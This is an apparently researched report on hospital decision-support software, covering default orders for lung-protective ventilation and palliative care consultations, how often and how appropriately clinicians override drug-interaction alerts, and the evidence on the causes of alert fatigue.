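Use of low volumes rose in some ICUs and changed little or inconsistently in others. The team interviewed clinicians to find out why, and PAIR Center reports three possible explanations. Less experienced clinicians may rely more on the software, while experienced ones keep their habits. Units where doctors and therapists work closely together may find it easier to apply a recommended practice. The pandemic may also have changed how familiar everyone was with low volumes.

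All three explanations are plausible, and the second fits how ventilation works, since an order has little effect if the therapist disagrees with it. But 4,412 patients across 12 units is an average of fewer than 370 per unit, spread over more than two years and three conditions. Results would have differed between units by chance even if the settings had worked equally well everywhere. The interviews are therefore more useful for choosing what to test next than for explaining the differences.

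### Why a default seemed to work in Bristol

An earlier study in England had made ventilation defaults look more promising. In *Increasing compliance with low tidal volume ventilation in the ICU* (2016), Bourdeaux, Thomas and colleagues changed the starting volume on the ventilator itself. Their 20-bed unit had six newer ventilators, which could calculate 6 ml/kg from a patient's height, and six older ones, which started everyone at a factory setting of 520 ml. Nurses took whichever ventilator was next available. Over the first 20 hours, the 125 patients on the newer ventilators received an average of 6.10 ml/kg, compared with 6.47 ml/kg for the 182 patients on the older ones.

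The study was small and had no formal randomisation, but it had a comparison group treated over the same period, so a general trend towards smaller breaths can't easily explain the result. The newer machines may have differed in other ways that mattered, though Bourdeaux and colleagues describe the two models' functions and screens as similar.

The Bristol and Pennsylvania results conflict less than they appear to. The Bristol difference of 0.37 ml/kg is about 26 ml per breath for a patient of 70 kg, and both averages were already below INPUT's threshold of 6.5 ml/kg. In INPUT, a drop of that size would improve a patient's score only during hours when the volume would otherwise have been just above the threshold. Bristol's new default also replaced a poor one, a fixed 520 ml. That is 6.9 ml/kg for someone with a predicted weight of 75 kg but 8.7 ml/kg for someone of 60 kg, so the old setting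 was worst for short patients.

It probably also mattered whether the default was in the ventilator or in the doctor's order. In Bristol, a clinician who switched on the ventilator and did nothing else delivered the default. In Pennsylvania, a doctor who accepted the default only gave an instruction, and a therapist still had to set the ventilator. Bristol had no respiratory therapists, and doctors, some nurses and some physiotherapists adjusted the ventilators themselves. Nobody has tested the two locations against each other, so this is an inference from two very different studies.

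The longer measurement period in INPUT may also have diluted the order's effect. During the 20 hours that Bourdeaux and colleagues followed, volumes fell faster on the older machines, so the gap narrowed but did not close. INPUT covered 72 hours, which gave staff more time to move away from the initial order.

The Bristol team also put up two large wall screens that showed each patient's current volume and turned red above 8 ml/kg. Anyone at the bedside could see the warning and act on it, whoever had placed the order. Before the screens, volumes took an estimated 4.2 hours to fall back below 8 ml/kg. This fell to 1.4 hours in the first year with the screens and 0.66 hours in the third. The screens may account for only part of the improvement, because this part of the study was a before-and-after comparison with only 76 patients in the "before" group, and volumes were slowly falling in ICUs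 generally.

Chance is another possible explanation, because small early studies often show better results than the large trials that follow. For example, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) report in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* that prompts to reduce diabetes drugs in older adults showed modest improvement in a pilot but no effect in a later randomised trial across a large health system.

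### A default that sent more patients to a specialist

Palliative care treats the symptoms and stress of serious illness, and patients can have it alongside attempts at a cure. Doctors often ask for it late or not at all. In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) tested palliative care consultations by default in 11 American hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure.

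Courtright and co-author Scott Halpern explained how this worked to Smith, a host of the *GeriPal* podcast. At 2 p.m. on a patient's second day in hospital, the software created an order for a palliative care consultation. The doctor in charge then saw a message that explained why the patient qualified and how to cancel. The order stayed inactive for 24 hours, then went to the palliative care team like any other. Cancelling took about as much effort as placing an order normally does.

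Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of these orders, according to Raeke (2024) in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*. Judged by orders alone, the default worked very well. The palliative care team saw 43.9% of patients in the default group, compared with 16.6% under usual care, but nearly half of the patients with a default order never had a consultation even though doctors left the order in place.

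Staffing helps explain the shortfall. The researchers neither encouraged nor forbade hospitals to hire more palliative care staff, and few hospitals made lasting additions. Teams with more requests than they could handle chose whom to see, and the trial did not systematically record how they chose. Some patients also died or went home before a team saw them. Halpern told Smith that the researchers had planned for a rise of about 30 points and had never expected the teams to see everyone.

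The default therefore changed both the order and the care, though it changed the order much more. Its effect on patients is harder to judge. The main outcome was length of stay. Among the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours, the median stay was 0.53% shorter in the default group (95% confidence interval from 3.51% shorter to 2.53% longer). Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the stays as 4.9 and 5 days. Deaths in hospital were also similar. Patients in the default group more often left with a do-not-resuscitate order and more often went to a hospice for end-of-life care.

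The researchers also estimated the effect on patients who had a consultation only because of the default, and found that it shortened their median stay by 9.6%. Simple arithmetic gives a reason for caution. The default added consultations for about 27 patients in every 100. If each of them had stayed 9.6% less, the overall reduction would have been about

0.27 × 9.6% ≈ 2.6%

The trial's own estimate for all patients was 0.53%. Its confidence interval includes 2.6%, and medians do not average this simply, so the figures are compatible. But the 9.6% depends on extra assumptions, including that the default affected length of stay only through the consultation. That assumption fails if a doctor read the message and then talked to the family without calling the specialists.

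Length of stay is also a questionable measure of whether palliative care helps. Halpern told Smith that the trial used it because hospitals had justified these services by the bed-days they saved. He said that he and Courtright had sworn never to use it as a main outcome again. Whether patients got the care they wanted would be a better measure, but Halpern said researchers have no good way to measure that. More discharges to hospices may mean that care matched patients' wishes better, though the trial could not confirm this.

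A later trial in 17 ICUs had a similar result. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* describes how the software prompted doctors to record whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why. Length of stay did not change significantly, but discharges to hospice rose from 7.3% to 10.9%, according to CAPC's *Clinical trial evaluates electronic nudges to improve ICU clinicians serious illness communication*.

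### When an order setting reaches the patient

A default is most likely to change a patient's care when the order takes little further work to carry out. A pharmacist can simply fill a prescription for a generic drug, but a palliative care consultation needs an hour of a specialist's time, and low-volume ventilation needs a therapist's agreement. Staff often don't act even on direct advice about ventilation. In *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation*, a study of 13 ICUs, they carried out 48% of an alert's recommendations within two hours.

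Hospitals can instead target the staff who carry out the order. In *Respiratory Therapist-Driven Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Is Associated With Increased Lung Protective Ventilation*, Berg, Evans and colleagues report more lung-protective ventilation after a Midwestern hospital gave respiratory therapists a protocol for running the ventilators. All the adult ICUs adopted it on the same day, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. INPUT also targeted therapists, with its prompt in the charting, and found no significant gain. Asking therapists to explain a setting may have much less effect than putting them in charge of it.

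A default directly affects only the initial order, so later changes can undo its effect. A prescription is usually final once the doctor signs it, but clinicians can change a ventilator setting at every shift. For a default to keep affecting a continuing treatment, clinicians have to leave it in place at each of those decisions, or the software has to prompt them again.

A default can improve care less when the desired practice is already common, but this does not explain INPUT's result very well. Patients there spent a median of 45.7% of the measured time on low volumes, which left plenty of room to improve. The reasons for using higher volumes matter more. Some doctors avoid low volumes unless they are sure of ARDS, because they expect the patient to need more sedation. Kerlin and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in patients without ARDS that found no difference in deaths or time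 on the ventilator. Doctors with that view had a reason to change the default, much like doctors who thought 10 tablets were too few for a broken ankle.

Another trial, led by the University of Minnesota, may soon help to settle how much an order form can affect ventilation. It compares 10 hospitals, some of which get a simpler ventilator order that calculates predicted body weight and asks for the patient's height if it is missing. DecenTrialz lists the trial as due to finish by the end of 2026. A clear rise in time on low-volume ventilation would suggest that an order form can change ventilation after all, even when the default is not on the machine itself.

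## How often are alerts overridden, and how often wrongly?

Ordering software logs how clinicians respond to alerts, so researchers have counted overrides in dozens of hospitals. Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts; the average was 80% in one recent review and 90% in another. Many of these overrides are correct. Reviewers in three American studies approved 45%, 60% and 68% of the overrides they checked, though those figures depend heavily on the reviewers' rules and samples. Trials have not shown that interaction alerts protect patients from harm.

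### The average override rate

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90% (85% to 95%).

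These averages cover very different hospitals. The 2024 review reports an I² of 100%, an estimate that almost all the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so the rate at any one hospital can easily fall outside it.

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) lists 34 studies that show how both averages can arise. Of the 29 studies with an override rate for interaction alerts, 12 put it at 90% or more and 11 put it below 80%. The average is 81% if each study counts equally and 90% if each alert does. The second figure is higher because 3.1 million of the 4 million alerts came from one study of ten American sites, where clinicians overrode 91%. The two reviews used more elaborate weights, so this may not fully explain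 why they disagree.

Override rates above 90% are common at single hospitals, but not every review finds an average that high. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate of 95.2% for medication alerts of all kinds at two Riyadh hospitals. But prescribers observed at work on three English cardiology wards overrode 69% of 199 alerts (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

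*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), also covers other types of alert and gives override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The low end is doubtful because the review lists 46.2% for a hospital study whose own abstract gives 73.3%. The review also gives the wrong override rate for the Partners primary care clinics, 53.4%. Slight and colleagues reported that doctors there overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts, and that 53.4% of the overrides reviewed involved the ten most common pairs of drug classes.

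### What moves the rate

A hospital's override rate depends largely on which alerts its software shows, so it can change even when doctors' decisions don't. Partners had spent years pruning its interaction rules before Slight and colleagues measured the 60% rate. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinicians overrode 95.7% of 16,011 alerts at another Massachusetts centre, which had just installed a commercial record system. Those alerts covered only interactions that the researchers considered high priority.

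One badly fitting rule can produce a large share of alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions. A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner triggered half of those alerts.

Repeated alerts also raise the override rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. The alerts fired for refills as well as new prescriptions, and each additional alert made an override more likely. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can take a drug will usually make the same decision at the next refill, adding another override to the log.

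Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor gets alerts for ten patients, changes the drug for five and keeps it for the other five. The override rate is 50%. If the five who keep the drug collect it monthly, and the alert fires each time, a year's log will contain 60 overrides and 5 acceptances:

60 / (60 + 5) = 92%

The doctor made the same ten decisions in both cases.

The rate also depends on what counts as an override. A doctor may dismiss an alert and then cancel the order ten minutes later, but a log that records only the first click will still show an override. In a quarter of the overrides that Edrees and colleagues reviewed, the patient never received the drug. At the hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, pharmacists checked some of the overrides afterwards and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Prescribers accepted about four-fifths of those recommendations.

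Doctors sometimes override an alert but say they will follow its advice. In 61% of the overrides that Slight and colleagues reviewed, the doctor had chosen "Will monitor as recommended" or "Will adjust dose as recommended". If that proportion held for every override at Partners, counting those answers as acceptances would cut the override rate from 60% to about 24%. But many of the doctors did not do what they had said they would, so the lower rate would understate how often doctors disregarded the advice.

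Villa Zapata and colleagues list a second Massachusetts study with the same number of alerts as Slight's (24,849) over the same length of time. It has 13,766 overrides (55%), compared with 14,966 (60%) in Slight's. If these are the same alerts, two teams calculated different override rates from the same log, and a review that includes both studies counts the alerts twice.

A few prescribers who receive many alerts can also strongly affect the overall override rate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports on 4,120 alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. But 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5%, while the average rate among the other 544 was 70%.

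### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers usually judge overrides against written criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and their own clinical experience. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers agreed closely, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A high score shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lax.

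Slight and colleagues randomly chose eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so their results describe heavy overriders, not typical doctors. An expert panel first screened the 496 cases and classed 158 (32%) as inappropriate, mostly because the two drugs together raised the risk of a serious problem such as serotonin syndrome, an abnormal heart rhythm or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The other 338 counted as appropriate.

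The reason a doctor picked seems to have affected this classification. The panel sent a case to chart review if the doctor had chosen "Patient has already tolerated combination", "No reasonable alternatives" or "Other". The published counts imply that the appropriate group included all 78 "already tolerated" cases and all 80 cases in which the doctor chose "Other" and typed nothing. In at least 146 of the 158 inappropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose. An override of the citalopram and tramadol alert would therefore have passed the screen if the doctor chose "already tolerated", but might well have failed it if the doctor promised to monitor.

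The chart review found evidence of the promised action, or support for the stated reason, in 214 of these 338 overrides. Doctors had promised to monitor in 121 of the 338 cases, but the record showed monitoring in only 43 of those. On the looser standard, 68% of all the overrides were acceptable, compared with 43% if an override also has to pass the chart review.

Edrees and colleagues judged 45.4% of overrides appropriate, but this average is a product of how they sampled. They reviewed all 193 overrides of the highest-severity alerts and approved 0.5%, which is one override. They also reviewed a sample of 371 overrides of other high-priority alerts and approved 68.7%. The highest-severity alerts made up a third of the cases reviewed but only about 1% of the 15,318 overrides at the centre. Weighting each group by its true size gives a much higher figure:

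(193 × 0.5% + 15,125 × 68.7%) / 15,318 ≈ 68%

This estimate is rough because the 371 overrides were a stratified sample and may not represent the others exactly. It still suggests that the doctors there were right more often than not.

It is more worrying that the reviewers approved only one of the 193. Clinicians overrode 87% of these highest-severity alerts, compared with 96% of the others, so the most serious warnings had little extra influence. The criteria may exaggerate the problem, because these interactions had already been designated as hard stops and the reviewers probably assumed from the start that almost nobody should prescribe the two drugs together.

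Other reviewers have been far more lenient. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The 3.2% appears to come from the hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, where a pharmacist recommended a change for that share of reviewed overrides. A pharmacist presumably needs stronger grounds to raise a concern with a colleague than a researcher needs to judge an override inappropriate under written criteria. Small samples also widen the range. In Poly's tables, the lowest share of appropriate overrides for interaction alerts is 0%, from an intensive care study for which Villa Zapata and colleagues list only 15 such overrides.

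### What happens to 100 alerts

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital with an older system built in-house. Clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts, and they overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate.

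Of every 100 alerts, then, clinicians overrode about 73 and accepted 27. They were right to override 44 of the 73 (60%) and wrong to override the other 29. If they were also right to accept all 27, the alerts divide like this:

| | Deserved action | Did not deserve action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Overridden | 29 | 44 | 73 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

So 56 of the 100 alerts warranted action, and clinicians acted on 27 of those (48%). The log doesn't record whether they read the other 29 carefully before overriding them.

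The zero in the table is an assumption, because Nanji and colleagues reviewed overrides and, like most researchers in this field, did not report whether clinicians were right to accept the other alerts. A doctor may accept a pointless alert because changing the drug is quicker than justifying an override, or because the warning sounds frightening. The patient may then get a less effective drug.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* suggests how wrong the assumption could be. Its reviewers checked 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the alerts that were not overridden, at most about 15% of those alerts were relevant. The researchers chose drugs with frequently overridden alerts, expecting low relevance, so the figure at Nanji's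 hospital was probably higher.

The effect on the worked example is easy to calculate. Let *o* be the override rate, *a* the share of overrides that were appropriate and *r* the share of accepted alerts that deserved action. The share of deserving alerts that got action is then

(1 − *o*) × *r* / [(1 − *o*) × *r* + *o* × (1 − *a*)]

With Nanji's figures, *o* is 0.733 and *a* is 0.6:

| Accepted alerts that deserved action (*r*) | Alerts that deserved action, per 100 | Share of those that got it |
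|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 | 48% |
| 50% | 43 | 31% |
| 15% | 33 | 12% |

If the optimistic assumption is wrong, fewer alerts warranted action, and doctors acted on a smaller share of those that did.

Another weakness of the example is that its two percentages cover different alerts. The 73.3% is for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers approved 96.5% of the allergy overrides, 98% of the duplicate-drug overrides and, according to Poly's tables, 62% of the interaction overrides. An average of about 60% must therefore include other types of alert, presumably suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's kidney function (where reviewers approved only 2.2% of overrides) or age (26.4%).

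Using interaction alerts alone avoids the mismatch. Poly's tables give a 68.2% override rate for interaction alerts at Nanji's hospital. Of every 100 such alerts, clinicians rightly overrode 42, wrongly overrode 26 and accepted 32. If every acceptance was right, clinicians acted on 32 of the 58 alerts that deserved action, or 55%. This is still about half, but it still depends on that untested assumption.

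### Do wrong overrides harm patients?

Adverse drug events, meaning injuries caused by a medicine, are more common after overrides that reviewers consider inappropriate. Edrees and colleagues found 29 such events in the 423 cases where the patient received the drug after an override. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly's review examined adverse drug events, and the review lists an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five.

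This does not show that accepting the alerts would have prevented the injuries. Reviewers tend to class the most dangerous drug combinations as inappropriate, so those patients would have faced a higher risk however carefully the doctor had made the decision. These patients may also have been sicker, with fewer safe alternatives. Reviewers found no adverse event in roughly nine in ten patients who received a drug after an inappropriate override.

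A better test is to compare patients whose doctors get alerts with patients whose doctors do not. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for such comparisons published from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found only seven randomised trials and one prospective cohort study, covering 43,413 patients (*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*). They report these results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference:

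| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Targeted adverse drug interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

The alerts probably changed some prescriptions, but nobody has shown that this helped patients. The interval for adverse interactions runs from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase, which is consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm. The death rate was about twice as high with alerts (0.14% of patients, compared with 0.07% without), but deaths were very rare and the difference was not statistically significant.

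An Australian study by Baysari, Li and colleagues, *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, supports the same conclusion. It compared two hospitals whose new electronic record had interaction alerts with three whose new record did not, which separates the effect of the alerts from that of the record system. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 charts from the six months before the change and the six months after. The alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm.

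Baysari's figures also show that benefits are hard to detect because few potential interactions lead to harm. Three-quarters of patients had at least one potential interaction during their stay, but only 200 of the 37,229 potential interactions (about 0.5%) led to harm. Those 200 cases were spread over two groups of hospitals and two periods, an average of 50 per group in each period, so the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in harm.

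Most researchers measure outcomes that are more common than harm. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of work in primary and long-term care, lists only five studies with harm as their main outcome. The others used outcomes such as prescribing errors. For example, a Dutch trial in nine intensive care units tested a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary by AONL, an American association of nurse leaders. This is better evidence than a change in how clinicians respond to alerts, because it counts the drugs patients received. It doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm, because interactions seldom injure anyone.

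The evidence looks better for decision support in general. An AHRQ review covering many kinds of medication alerts found moderate evidence that ordering systems with decision support reduce medication errors, and weaker evidence that they reduce adverse drug events. In one early randomised trial, errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, but the system tested was built locally. AHRQ also found that most studies measured either benefits or unwanted effects such as alert fatigue, but not both, which made the net benefit hard to estimate.

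### Why the rate does not measure judgement

Suppose 100 alerts appear and only 10 of them matter. A doctor who acts on exactly those 10 has an override rate of 90% and makes no mistakes. A doctor who ignores those 10 and acts on 10 others also has a rate of 90%, but makes 20 mistakes: 10 missed warnings and 10 needless changes. A doctor who accepts every alert has a rate of 0% and makes 90 mistakes.

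When clinicians override allergy alerts, they are usually right. In a separate study led by Slight, clinicians overrode 81% of these alerts for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients, and reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. Often the patient had already taken the drug without trouble and the allergy record was wrong.

Results can also differ widely for the same kind of alert. EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, reports on 37,100 alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that advised a different dose because of a patient's kidney function. Clinicians overrode every alert, and reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. In the outpatient kidney study described above, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of the overrides they examined appropriate. Together, these figures imply about 10 wrong overrides per 100 alerts at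 the hospital and about 55 per 100 in the outpatient clinics.

A change of software can have a similar effect. Poly's tables include two studies of intensive care units at Brigham and Women's, from before and after the hospital replaced its home-grown record system with a commercial one:

| Type of alert | Period | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
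| Kidney function | 2009–2011 | 74.4% | 27.0% | 54 |
| Kidney function | 2016–2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2009–2011 | 87.1% | 57.0% | 37 |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2016–2017 | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |

The last column is approximate because reviewers examined only selected alerts of each type. Even so, the new system showed many trivial alerts about potassium and magnesium, which clinicians were right to dismiss. Anyone who tracked only the override rate would have wrongly concluded that clinicians had become more careless about kidney function.

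Clinicians came to override so few of the alerts for older patients that wrong overrides almost disappeared. The share of overrides that were appropriate still fell from 57% to 14%, so that share is a misleading measure of their judgement.

To measure clinicians' judgement, researchers would have to review a sample of accepted alerts as well as overrides, then report how many of the important alerts clinicians acted on and how many of the unimportant ones they dismissed. Villa Zapata and colleagues suggest another measure, the number of alerts linked to reports of adverse events. Either measure would require someone to read patients' records. Hospitals and researchers can calculate the override rate from the log, which helps explain why they so often settle for it.

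## Why do clinicians dismiss alerts, and what reduces it?

Clinicians dismiss most alerts largely because most alerts require no action for the patient at hand. The number of alerts, repeated alerts and screen design probably matter too, but researchers have not cleanly separated their effects. When hospitals switched off less important alerts, clinicians accepted the remaining ones only a few percentage points more often. Switching off an alert can also remove a warning that some patient needed, and few studies have checked how often that happens.

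### What each explanation predicts

Clinicians may dismiss an alert because they have read it and seen that it is irrelevant to the patient, which is a good decision and not a sign of fatigue. They may also stop paying attention to an alert they have seen many times, which is called desensitisation. Or they may have too much information and too little time to pick out the alerts that matter, which is called cognitive overload.

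| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Clinicians act on relevant alerts and dismiss the others, however many they receive |
| Desensitisation | The response to a new alert starts high and falls as the same clinicians keep seeing it |
| Overload | The same clinicians accept fewer alerts when they are busier or their patients are more complicated |

A high override rate is consistent with all three explanations, and asking clinicians doesn't settle the matter either. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, they blamed irrelevance, bad timing, time pressure and information overload. One participant said that staff felt no fatigue because the local alerts were too ineffective to rely on, so clinicians can evidently ignore alerts without being tired of them.

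### Workload and repeated alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether overload and desensitisation explain dismissals, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts, which warn of interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders but almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts had little room to fall, so the reminders provide a better test of the two explanations.

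Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year accepted reminders at about the same rate as their colleagues. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. Both reductions are relative, so a 30% reduction would take a rate of 20% to 14%.

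Time pressure within a visit could still affect whether clinicians dismiss alerts, because the workload result is based on visits per year. By that measure, a part-time doctor with very short appointments has a light workload.

Simple arithmetic could also explain much of the 30%. Suppose a doctor has time to act on a fixed number of reminders per visit. The median clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit, and one more would lower the acceptance rate by

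1 − 3.2 / 4.2 = 24%

That is within the confidence interval. The doctor would be doing just as much as before, and only the rate would fall.

The result for repeats doesn't distinguish desensitisation from irrelevance, because a reminder that a clinician has already considered is both familiar and less informative. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it. This pattern could arise because clinicians had stopped reading the reminders or because they had already made up their minds about the patient.

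Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation more directly by following six new reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because patients who came in later had been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

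After adjustment, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Clinicians' confidence in their own knowledge may therefore also affect whether they accept alerts.

### The same warnings in a new system

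Irrelevance is probably not the only reason clinicians dismiss alerts. If it were, they would respond to a warning about the same drug pair in much the same way in any system. But when Brigham and Women's Hospital moved its outpatient clinics to a commercial record system in 2015, acceptance of medium-severity drug interaction alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*).

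It also fell for identical drug pairs. Adding up the six common medium-severity pairs that Wright and colleagues list gives these totals for six months under each system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,541 | 5,685 |
| Accepted alerts | 682 | 463 |
| Acceptance rate | 26.8% | 8.1% |

The acceptance rate fell by 70%, but the number of accepted alerts fell by only 32%. Much of the drop in the rate therefore came from the new system producing more alerts for the same pairs, an increase that Wright and colleagues could not fully explain. The rest of the drop is hard to attribute to irrelevant alerts, although the two periods covered different seasons and two of the six pairs included an antibiotic.

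Wright and colleagues mainly blame the design of the new alerts. The old system showed an alert as soon as the doctor selected a drug. The new one showed alerts only when the doctor signed, after most of the ordering work was done, and could show alerts for several orders together. The doctor could dismiss them all with one click and no longer had to give a reason.

In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the least severe interaction alerts unless a user asked for them, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle group. This suggests that alert volume affects acceptance, but less than the change of system did. However, interactions were just one kind of medication alert, so the total fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, and a larger cut might have had more effect.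 Clinicians who had already lost trust in the alerts may also have been slow to regain it.

### Why most alerts are false

An alert rule can catch nearly every real problem and still be wrong most of the time, because real problems are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 drug orders create a problem that needs action. The rule catches 9 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 10% of the 990 harmless orders, which adds 99 false alerts. The share of alerts that are true is

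9 / (9 + 99) = 8.3%

A rule that caught all 10 problems would raise the share of alerts that flag real problems to only 9.2%. Flagging 5% of harmless orders instead of 10% would raise it to about 15%. Designers therefore gain more from cutting false alerts than from making the rule more sensitive.

The invented figure is close to the real one in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, where only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or warned of something the doctors had already dealt with.

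If a doctor sees 50 alerts a day from the invented rule, about 4 will be true and 46 false. If it takes 30 seconds to read an alert and check the patient's record, all 50 take 25 minutes, or about 6 minutes for each real problem. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread saves that time and is right 46 times out of 50. The doctor may also go a long time without noticing a mistake, since few interactions cause injury.

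Irrelevant alerts can therefore make clinicians less attentive. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it turns out to be useful. A doctor who accepted 8.3% of the alerts at random would catch one real problem every three days and miss about a dozen in the same period.

The blood-thinner alerts in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* had an even lower share of true problems. The hospital's system, in Leuven, Belgium, checked for conflicting prescriptions up to seven days before and after each order, so doctors who correctly switched a patient from one blood thinner to another triggered an alert. Most overrode it, typically explaining that the patient would not be taking both. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found 88 patients who were on both drugs, with a high risk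 of major bleeding, although their doctors had given the same explanation. The researchers consider this strong evidence of alert fatigue. It is certainly evidence of inattention, but occasional slips among thousands of correct decisions could also produce this 1.1% error rate.

Doctors at Leuven overrode 88.2% of the most severe interaction alerts, yet in a survey 88.4% of 173 doctors there called the interaction alerts moderately to very useful. A doctor can override most alerts and still value the others, and may act on an overridden alert in another way, such as by ordering a heart tracing. Nearly half said that an alert had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months. Only about a tenth of the doctors invited took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Doctors also disagreed about the blood-thinner alert, which 31% of those who answered the relevant question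 placed among the most useful and 36% among the least useful.

### Few researchers define alert fatigue

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for definitions that would let a researcher decide whether alert fatigue was present. They found one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

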